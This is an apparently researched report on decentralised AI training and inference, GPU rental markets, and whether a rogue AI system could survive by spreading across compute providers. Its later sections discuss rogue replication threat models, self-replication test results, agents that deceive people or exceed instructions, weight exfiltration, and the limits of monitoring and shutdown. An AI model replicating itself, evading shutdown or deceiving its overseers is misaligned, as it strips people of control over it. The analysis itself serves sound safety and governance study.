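A language model writes one token at a time, and each token must pass through all the model's layers in order. If 17 homes each held a share of the layers, every token would have to pass through all 17 before the next could start. At 50 milliseconds per hop, each token would take 0.85 seconds and a 500-token answer about seven minutes. A hop between GPUs in one server takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond.

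The 17 homes could serve many users at once, since one home can work on one user's token while the next home works on another's. Total output might then be respectable, but each user would still wait seven minutes. An AI agent working through a long task would be slowed badly, because each step depends on the one before.

Toth and Oprisa try to avoid this delay with a model that refines a whole passage each time the data passes through the chain of machines. They tested the speed of a 75.8-billion-parameter configuration on three machines connected over the internet, but their results on text quality come from much smaller models. The model has to be trained for this method from the start, so someone who has downloaded an ordinary model can't use the method.

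Putting a complete copy of the model on every node avoids the delay, since only the text of the questions and answers has to cross the internet. A thousand nodes with a hundred different owners can serve about as many users as a thousand identical nodes in one building. If a provider closes an account that holds ten of the nodes, the service loses one percent of its capacity.

Prime Intellect, a start-up, has already spread work over many nodes in roughly this way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how more than 800 nodes generated worked solutions to problems for a model called INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect then trained the model on these solutions.

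### How good are the models that anyone can download?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results from many tests into one score. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. The margins of error for these two scores overlap, so the average lag is better evidence than any single pair of models.

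The gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch hasn't published a newer general figure, but its research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 comparison of cyber capabilities in which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

The general gap may be longer than four months as well. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be nearly eight months. But the private tests behind this argument may exaggerate the gap, because testers sometimes use open models through outside companies that run them badly.

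Even with an eight-month lag, anyone who can rent a node can run very capable models. In a test that Epoch published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Models small enough to run on gaming cards are further behind, but an Epoch analysis from August 2025 found that they match the frontier within a year.

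Providers can't undo the release of a model's weights, and closing one account doesn't stop copies running elsewhere. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, told reporters that once a model is out "it's impossible to contain access", according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. The lag in capability applies only to models that companies choose to release, so a rogue system that had copied its own closed weights out of a laboratory could be as capable as the best model in the world.

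### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

When several machines train a model together, each usually holds a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each batch, every machine calculates how it would adjust each parameter. The machines then average these adjustments, called gradients, and apply the average, so all the copies stay identical.

This means sending an update for every parameter after every batch. Epoch AI calculates what that would involve for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second:

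- Each exchange moves 32 bits per parameter in each direction, or 43 trillion bits in total, which takes about eight days.
- Training takes about 235,000 exchanges, or roughly 5,000 years.

If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest model that could be trained this way would have about 600 million parameters.

Home computers also lack the memory to train large models. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the gradients and several running averages as well as the weights. For DeepSeek-V3 that comes to almost 11,000 GB, 32 times the memory needed to run it at 4 bits.

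Distance adds further delays. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection delays data, and that even the speed of light becomes a limit over long distances. He considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. He thought training across several small data centres was more realistic, because companies can lay more fibre between them.

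### Letting sites work alone between updates

Low-communication training reduces the need for fast links by having sites exchange updates less often. The best-known method, DiLoCo, came from Arthur Douillard and colleagues in 2023. In a simple version, each round has four steps:

1. All sites start with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site trains alone for *H* batches, which changes its weights to *θᵣ*.
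3. Each site calculates its total change, *Δᵣ* = *θ* − *θᵣ*.
4. The sites average their changes to get *Δ*, and all adopt the new weights *θ* − *αΔ*, where *α* sets the size of the step.

Douillard and colleagues increased *H*, the number of training steps between synchronizations, to 500 with only a small loss of quality. This cuts the data sent by a factor of 500. For DeepSeek-V3, it would reduce communication time from 5,000 years to ten.

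Sites can also shrink each update. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) presents SparseLoCo, a method that sends only the largest changes. In the version that *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes, a site divides its changes into groups of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest from each group. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per group. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. The site saves what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent.

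In theory, the two savings together would cut DeepSeek-V3's communication time to less than a month. No published run has combined savings that large on a model of that size. Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 batches, and at that interval, by the same calculation, communication would take more than a year.

These methods also waste some computation, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them gives a worse model than training together would. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single data centre, and 10,000 sites about six times. Epoch considers this significant but not prohibitive, since a project can train for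 longer or find more machines. Rahman (2026) simulated such training for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that a well-funded developer could train large models on many small sites, though less efficiently as the number of sites grew.

DiLoCo still requires each site to hold a whole model, which rules out most homes. Some projects therefore split the model between sites during training too. Larger models suit this method better, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between sites but quadruples the computation, so sites spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis Research, a start-up, compressed this data by up to 100 times and trained two models, one with 8 billion parameters and another, trained on volunteers' machines, with 7.5 billion. Both are still about a hundredth of the size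 of DeepSeek-V3.

### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, trained in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and used a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10²² operations. It trained on up to 14 nodes connected over the internet, with up to 112 H100s in total. Each node trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates, so the nodes were computing 82 percent of the time.

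INTELLECT-1 showed that low-communication training works, but the model was weak. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on the Capabilities Index, roughly level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller Chinese model from around the same time. The two models used similar amounts of training compute, so Epoch takes this as a sign that low-communication methods reduce quality only modestly.

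Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. As of March 2026 it was the largest run of its kind, according to Lidin and colleagues. It ran on Templar, the network that pools machines through a blockchain. Anybody with a node of at least eight B200s could join, whereas INTELLECT-1's organisers had approved each participant in advance.

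Anyone can join the network and be paid for useful work, so participants may try to cheat. A validator program tests a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one improves the model. It also gives a participant a negative score if their update helps more with random data than with their assigned data, which is a sign of copying. Each round, the validator accepts updates from at most 20 participants.

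Participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. Their connections were limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which a good home connection can reach, but their hardware was far beyond what homes have. With 20 participants, the run used at least 160 B200 GPUs. That was fewer GPUs than Akash listed at the time, but each one was much faster than an H100 and linked to at least seven others.

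Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama-2-70B. It did worse on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 80.6 percent to Llama's 84.3. This is a good result for scattered hardware, since Meta used almost twice as much training text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data since then may have made up for quality lost by training on scattered hardware. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, and they work for or with the company behind the run.

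The table below compares the two runs with Epoch AI's estimates for models from large AI developers. Epoch calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 6 × 10²² | one eighth |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
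| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 140 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,050 |

### Could scattered hardware catch up with the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI judged that large decentralised training runs were technically feasible but unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The largest so far had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4, and INTELLECT-1 had used about 8,000 times less. Compute for frontier training was growing about fivefold a year, while compute for decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. Epoch calculated that if both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in mid-2031.

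The growth rates alone don't settle the question. The gap shrinks fourfold each year, so a gap of exactly 1,000 would close in almost exactly five years, at the end of 2030. Epoch's conclusion therefore depends on whether decentralised projects can keep finding enough hardware. It considered two precedents:

- Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4.
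- Bitcoin's network consists of about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many as Grok 4 took.

From these, Epoch inferred that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. That period looks too long. At the current twentyfold a year, runs would grow by a factor of 50 in 1.3 years and by a factor of 5,000 in 2.8. Three to six years would fit growth of fourfold a year, which is the rate at which the gap with frontier runs closes. When growth ran out, decentralised runs would still be 20 to 160 times smaller than frontier ones, so Epoch's estimates support its conclusion more strongly than it claimed.

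Growth in decentralised training compute also seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier. That is just over fivefold growth a year, the same rate as frontier training. At that rate decentralised training would never catch up, but two runs are weak evidence, and a much larger run could quickly change the estimate.

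Epoch put the speed of Templar, the largest active network it found, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data centre. Covenant-72B's published settings imply that Templar ran at 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, with 20 participants processing about 236 million tokens in a round of just over 21 minutes. That is less than a tenth of Epoch's figure and about 1/3,700 of the data centre's speed. Epoch may have counted the chips' theoretical speed, or included machines whose updates the validator rejected.

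Enough hardware exists outside the largest companies to train a frontier model. The owners Epoch doesn't list had about 3.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, ten times as many as the largest data centres of the time. But a project would have to persuade a large share of those owners to contribute their chips instead of using them or renting them out. Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies owned enough for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. If those companies refused a developer, it would struggle to train a leading model anywhere else.

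A project doesn't have to match the frontier to produce a dangerous model, though, and the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Kimi K2.5 took less than a third of GPT-4's compute but scores 148 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. It took 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Decentralised runs could close that gap in about a year and a half even if their compute grows at the slower recent rate, but to match Kimi K2.5's ability they would also need comparable data and training methods. Epoch expects decentralised runs to trail the frontier, but not by much, and thinks they will limit what regulators can achieve by watching large data centres.

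A project can also skip most of the work by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. This stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because each can generate attempts independently, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

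In an independent test cited by Kryś and colleagues, INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the scattered hardware may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Erdil also cautioned that researchers didn't yet understand reinforcement learning as well as earlier kinds of training. Still, changing an existing model looks far more achievable on scattered hardware than training a leading one from scratch.

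### Who could switch off a scattered training run?

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that people often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In *decentralised* training, a community contributes the machines and no central body is in charge. Both use low-communication methods, but stopping a run poses different problems in each case.

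The obvious way to stop a distributed run is to contact the organisation in charge, which can halt every site. Its compute providers may find it harder to stop the run. If a developer rents five sites from five companies and one closes the account, the other four can carry on from the last shared update. Low-communication methods also make the structuring that worried Heim and colleagues harder to spot. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could delay some exchanges to avoid a regular traffic pattern.

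Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training may have no off-switch. In a true peer-to-peer network, machines would join without anyone's approval, check each other's work and agree on updates directly. If some of them disappeared, the others would reorganise and pass the current weights to replacements. No company could end the run by closing an account, and a government would have no single organisation it could order to stop. The same kind of network might also run models after training them. But Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had built a fully decentralised training network when they wrote in 2025.

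Covenant-72B came closer, and removing its participants one at a time would have done little to stop it. An average of 24 participants submitted updates each round, but only about 17 contributed to the model, so others were usually ready to replace anyone who left. At least 70 took part over the whole run. A neocloud that closed one participant's account would have disrupted the run briefly at most.

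Other parts of the run were much more centralised. Participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and the validator decided which updates to use. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, or someone had shut down the validator, training would have stopped until the organisers found a replacement. Moving to another storage company would probably have been quick, since compressed updates are small and many companies sell storage. The organisers have also published copies of the model from different stages of training under a licence that lets anybody reuse them, so another group could resume training from one of them on its own machines.

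## Can a customer that loses its account find capacity elsewhere?

A customer that has kept a copy of its model still needs to find a company with free machines. There were 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the hyperscalers at the end of 2025, but that total is a poor guide to how much the customer could rent, because it includes chips that others have already rented, possibly for years. Machines become available when an owner installs some that nobody has reserved, a contract ends, or a renter wants to pass on capacity it no longer needs.

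Some idle chips are not for rent. TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete* relays a New York Times report that xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, a figure that Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* takes from SpaceX's stock market prospectus. Ordinary customers probably never had a chance to rent the idle chips before Anthropic did.

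### From a sold-out market to a mixed one

In spring 2026, almost no GPU capacity was available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that on-demand GPUs of every type, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, had sold out. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour per GPU in March, up from a low of $1.70 in October 2025. When SemiAnalysis looked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had sold out completely, and most expected none of these chips to come off contract. Some of the largest neoclouds no longer sold single nodes. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to become available before August or September.

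SemiAnalysis has a stake in this market because it arranges rentals for clients and sells price data. But it has little to gain by admitting that it can't find 64 GPUs for its clients.

Prices understate a shortage like this one. Providers seldom change their on-demand rates, so when demand rises, capacity sells out at the usual price, and offering more money may not help. Spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, is an exception. Amazon's customers were paying $14 an hour for a B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April 2026, the last three months it covers.

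Rents kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, citing data from Ornn, a company that tracks and brokers GPU rentals.

Part of the market weakened in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, relaying a report by The Information, quotes an executive who said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. SpaceX cut its price for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12, according to a SemiAnalysis client note described in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). New Street Research, an investment research firm, thought SpaceX was only bringing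 small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

The weakness didn't extend to every chip. In the week to 28 November, the H200's price rose by almost 15 percent to $6.88, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Elon Musk said the same day that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk is a seller defending his prices, but his claim fits the rest of the evidence. A customer who wanted a few nodes of Blackwell chips in late November was probably better off than in March, but the evidence is less encouraging for customers who wanted large blocks.

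### What moving involves

After finding machines, a customer has to pass the new provider's account checks, move its files, and rebuild its software and network connections.

Account checks depend more on the length and value of the contract than on the number of GPUs. A self-service provider may ask for little more than an email address and a card. For contracts of three months or longer, providers typically want 25 percent of the price in advance, according to SemiAnalysis, so the customer also has to satisfy a finance department. A customer that splits its work among ten providers has to pass ten sets of checks.

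Moving the weights is quick. Mistral Large 4 takes up 525 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in seven minutes. The files need to be sent only once to a building with a thousand nodes, because the nodes can copy them from each other. Large datasets take much longer to move, and a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take more than nine days on the same connection. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Kulp in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* that a company that only trains models on a neocloud could move with "maybe some delay", but that moving a live database and the AI that depends on it would be harder.

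All this assumes that the old provider lets the customer collect its files. Companies that plan for a provider's bankruptcy can expect weeks of warning. A customer whose provider suspects it of running a rogue AI system may get none, and would then have only the copies it had stored elsewhere.

Rebuilding the software for one server can take an afternoon. The Call Center Doctors, a consultancy, rented a server with four H200s in autumn 2026 to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model. Getting the model to run stably took five attempts, each with 10 to 15 minutes of loading, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*. The consultancy paid the spot rate of $9.19 an hour, half the on-demand rate, and the provider took the machine back within minutes of the last test. The consultancy never let the model write code, because reviewers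 kept finding ways for that code to escape its restrictions, but a less careful customer would have skipped that review.

Large clusters need much more work on the network because thousands of GPUs have to exchange data, and one slow link can hold up the rest. IREN, a neocloud that supplies Microsoft, delayed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS* reports that one reason was a network upgrade Microsoft requested after IREN had handed over the first part of a site.

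### One node or 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a provider closes two customers' accounts. One customer was using a single node of eight H100s, enough to run one copy of a very large open-weight model, and the other was using 100,000 GPUs.

At the March 2026 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, the small customer's new eight-GPU node would cost about $13,700 for a 730-hour month. Later prices are higher, though they measure different things. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives separate figures for completed rentals and advertised rates. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) gives the price of Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which customers reserve in advance.

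| Date | What the H100 price measures | Per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | $9,900 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 | $13,700 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals at neoclouds | $2.74 | $16,000 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised on-demand rate | $3.53 | $20,600 |
| October 2026 | Amazon's Capacity Blocks | $5.97 | $34,900 |
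| Late November 2026 | Implied price from an unnamed index | $2.95 | $17,200 |

Chinese prices are similar. In October 2026 a provider in eastern China quoted 84,000 yuan (about $12,600) a month for an H100 server on a five-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Many small businesses could afford any of these prices for a month or two, though a one-year contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour with a 25 percent prepayment would require about $41,000 upfront.

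A small customer needs only one vacancy, from any provider. If each provider has an independent 5 percent chance of having a free node on a given day, a customer who asks 50 providers has a 92 percent chance of finding one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). In a shortage the chances aren't independent, because the same demand fills every provider's machines at once, so the customer might have to wait or accept an older chip. Brokers can shorten the search. Ornn, for example, finds short-term capacity at neoclouds and data centres for start-ups, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

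The large customer would pay about $172 million a month at the March price, but finding 12,500 nodes would be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis struggled to find eight. The customer needs a fifth as many GPUs as CoreWeave had in its fleet at the end of 2025. Neoclouds usually sign deals of this size as long contracts before they build the capacity. SemiAnalysis says typical large deals are for 50 or 100 megawatts, equivalent to about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The evicted customer would immediately need as much capacity as two of the larger deals provide.

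Suppliers can charge heavily for large amounts of compute at short notice. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis put the price at up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, about four times what the same capacity would cost at $3 per GPU-hour. The usual alternative is to order new capacity, but a new site takes months or years to build. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026).

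A large block of GPUs occasionally comes free. Anthropic signed with SpaceX in May 2026, and the reduced rate for the start-up period covered only May and June, which suggests that most of the 325,000 GPUs were available within about two months. SpaceX had them to spare partly because it had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that blamed delays in the connections and mismatched chips. An evicted customer can't count on another company having the same problem when it needs capacity. SpaceX was also willing to serve Anthropic, and could have refused it access to all of those GPUs.

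If the large customer runs models for users, it can spread its work over many smaller contracts and restore service gradually. A hundred nodes would restore less than 1 percent of its former capacity, but they could run a hundred copies of a model that fits on one node. A customer in the middle of a large training run would gain much less from the same hundred nodes.

### Parler and Unit 8200

Amazon Web Services stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, late on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon said that Parler had failed to remove violent posts, and gave it about a day's notice. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, warned users that the site might be down for up to a week, but it was down for five weeks. Other hosting companies refused it, and Matze said that its text-message suppliers, email suppliers and lawyers had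 also dropped it.

Parler returned on 15 February 2021, and NPR identified its new host as SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles. Existing users could log in, but their old posts were missing. Apple and Google had also removed the app from their stores. Apple restored it in May 2021, but Google did not until September 2022, so Parler had its website back long before it regained its full reach.

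The second customer was Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes of data, out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed the destination.

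There is no public account of whether the unit spent any time offline or how it replaced the AI services it lost. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would require a sustained rate of more than 100 gigabits a second, so the unit either had exceptionally fast connections or took longer than the sources suggested. Either way, seven weeks of warning allowed it to leave before Microsoft acted.

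We can't infer much from either case about how quickly a customer could replace thousands of GPUs. Parler used ordinary servers, which were plentiful in 2021, and lost five weeks mainly because companies didn't want to serve it. A GPU customer in spring 2026 could have faced both the same refusals and a shortage of machines. On the other hand, Parler was famous and had to restore a public site with millions of users' accounts. Somebody who wants to run one copy of a model on one node has far less to rebuild, and a new provider may not know that another company has just evicted them.

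Unit 8200's case is mainly about storage, but it shows that a well-resourced customer can move its data out quickly when it sees termination coming. Model weights are tiny compared with the 8,000 terabytes in that case, so a model's owner could copy them to another provider in minutes and then take its time finding GPUs.

### If demand for GPUs falls

A slump in the GPU market would help evicted customers at first. SemiAnalysis says that before late 2025, providers had more unsold GPUs and competed on price to keep them in use. If those conditions returned, the small customer could probably rent a node the same day. A neocloud with idle machines and interest to pay would also have more reason to accept a customer that others had refused.

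The large customer would benefit if a big AI developer gave up capacity. After the first three months, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic alone could free up 325,000 GPUs. CafeF reports that SpaceX is already offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027, at around $5 an hour, in case Anthropic doesn't renew its contract for them. Neither company has confirmed that Anthropic will leave, and IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Anthropic very probably wants more. Even if the chips become available, they would meet only half of the large customer's need.

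It is too early to call November's price cuts a slump. In June 2026, Epoch AI published estimates by two of its researchers that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. CafeF attributes part of the new surplus to American restrictions on shipping advanced chips to certain countries, which left some Asian markets with more capacity than they could use.

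A long slump could also reduce the number of independent providers. Kulp reports Gartner's prediction that four in five neoclouds could fail or be bought by the end of the decade. Gartner analyst Mark McDonald points out that the machines would pass to new owners. An evicted customer might then find plenty of available GPUs but far fewer companies renting them out.

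## Could a rogue AI system survive by spreading across providers?

Someone running one copy of a model on one node has a good chance of finding a new host after losing an account. A rogue AI system with copies at several providers might not need a new host, because closing one account would leave the other copies running. To last, though, it would have to keep paying its hosts and replace copies at least as fast as people removed them.

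### From loose weights to a system that pays its way

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, calls this rogue replication. In METR's definition, the AI can acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut those resources down.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes the steps a rogue AI system would have to complete to survive. First, a copy of its weights has to get outside its developer's control. The system then has to find money and pay for compute, and after that resist efforts to shut it down. METR found no decisive barrier to these steps. That doesn't make success likely, because the system has to complete all of them and could fail at a step that is difficult but not impossible.

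Researchers have disagreed about whether a rogue AI system would grow beyond 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,250 nodes of eight H100s. That is less than 0.2 percent of what owners other than the hyperscalers had at the end of 2025, so enough hardware exists, but paying for it would be harder. At the late November 2026 price of $2.95 per GPU-hour, renting that much would cost about $21.5 million a month. A system of a few nodes would cost far less and could persist whichever view is right.

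METR has since tested parts of this chain instead of trying to predict all of it. METR's Beth Barnes explained the method in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Researchers start with a story of how something very bad might happen, identify what the AI would have to do, such as finding compute to run a large model, and turn those activities into experiments.

The first step in the chain may be the hardest to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a developer that deleted every copy of a model might still be unable to prove that it had, and he rates the release of autonomous AI models as "almost impossible" to reverse. The rating is his own judgement, and he gives it while arguing that governments should act early.

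### What METR has concluded since

In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and concluded that rogue replication was very unlikely for any agents OpenAI developed over the next six months if progress stayed on trend.

METR based this on the length of the tasks the model could complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded about half the time on tasks of 2 hours 40 minutes. Under an aggressive projection, OpenAI's agents would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought that even 20 hours would fall short of what rogue replication requires. A rogue system would have to cope with police and fraud investigators, and agents tend to do worse in messy real settings than in tests.

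METR also listed tasks that it expected agents to fail at least half the time. One was setting up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails, which a system running on other people's servers would need to do constantly. A few months later, AkashGuard, the hackathon agent that replaced failed services on Akash, handled a much simpler version of this problem.

The six months have passed, so the conclusion no longer describes current systems. It also depended on OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not verified, and OpenAI had to approve the text before METR published it.

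METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents were plausibly able and motivated to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

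By then, agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. On such projects, they had probably passed the 20-hour upper limit METR had used. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries, which all matter a great deal for resisting shutdown.

These findings are less reassuring for a system spread across outside providers. The four companies were looking for rogue agents on their own systems, where they can read the agents' reasoning. METR thought monitoring this reasoning would probably work, because the most advanced models rely on ordinary language to think through hard tasks. A neocloud that rents out bare metal can't read any of that reasoning. The finding also holds only if somebody is already investigating. OpenAI didn't trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents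 until four days after it had ended.

### How well AI systems replicate in tests

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the clearest public trend in AI systems' ability to replicate themselves. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

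The tests use simplified versions of the steps an AI would take to copy itself onto new machines. The institute keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse, which is reasonable but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic the tests are. It says its tests don't capture everything that determines real-world impact, and that it may generally underestimate what models can do. The results cover models released up to October 2025, so current models may well do better.

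A model that succeeds in 60 percent of these tests could have a much lower chance of replicating in the real world. If replication took five steps and the model had an independent 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all five about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 55 percent, although each failure would give people an opportunity to notice.

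The tests measure ability, and the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In 2026, METR likewise knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, though it found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to get through hard tasks. A person could still deliberately start a replicating system, and the AI's own inclinations would then matter much less.

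### Could anyone stop a rogue system from paying for compute?

In 2024 several AI researchers debated this question on the forum LessWrong. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had argued that an AI able to replicate and adapt on its own could take the world past a point of no return. Richard Ngo found the threat unconvincing for systems of roughly human ability. He expected them to spend their time fighting off countermeasures at the fringes of society, while leading laboratories improved their own models with far more compute. He argued that a rogue system spending millions of dollars on compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities would have many ways to detect. Ngo accepted that it would be hard to stop such a system from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute.

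Ryan Greenblatt doubted this last point. He thought keeping a rogue system off legitimate compute would require stopping people from buying or renting servers with eight H100s, which could be quite difficult. Another participant said they had rented three such servers the week before without an identity check.

Hjalmar Wijk of METR agreed with Ngo about how much compute rogue systems could get, and with Greenblatt about removing them completely. Wijk thought the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply, and he did not claim they could get even 5 percent of it. But he thought roughly human-level systems might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted effort, because so many untracked GPUs were available to buy or rent.

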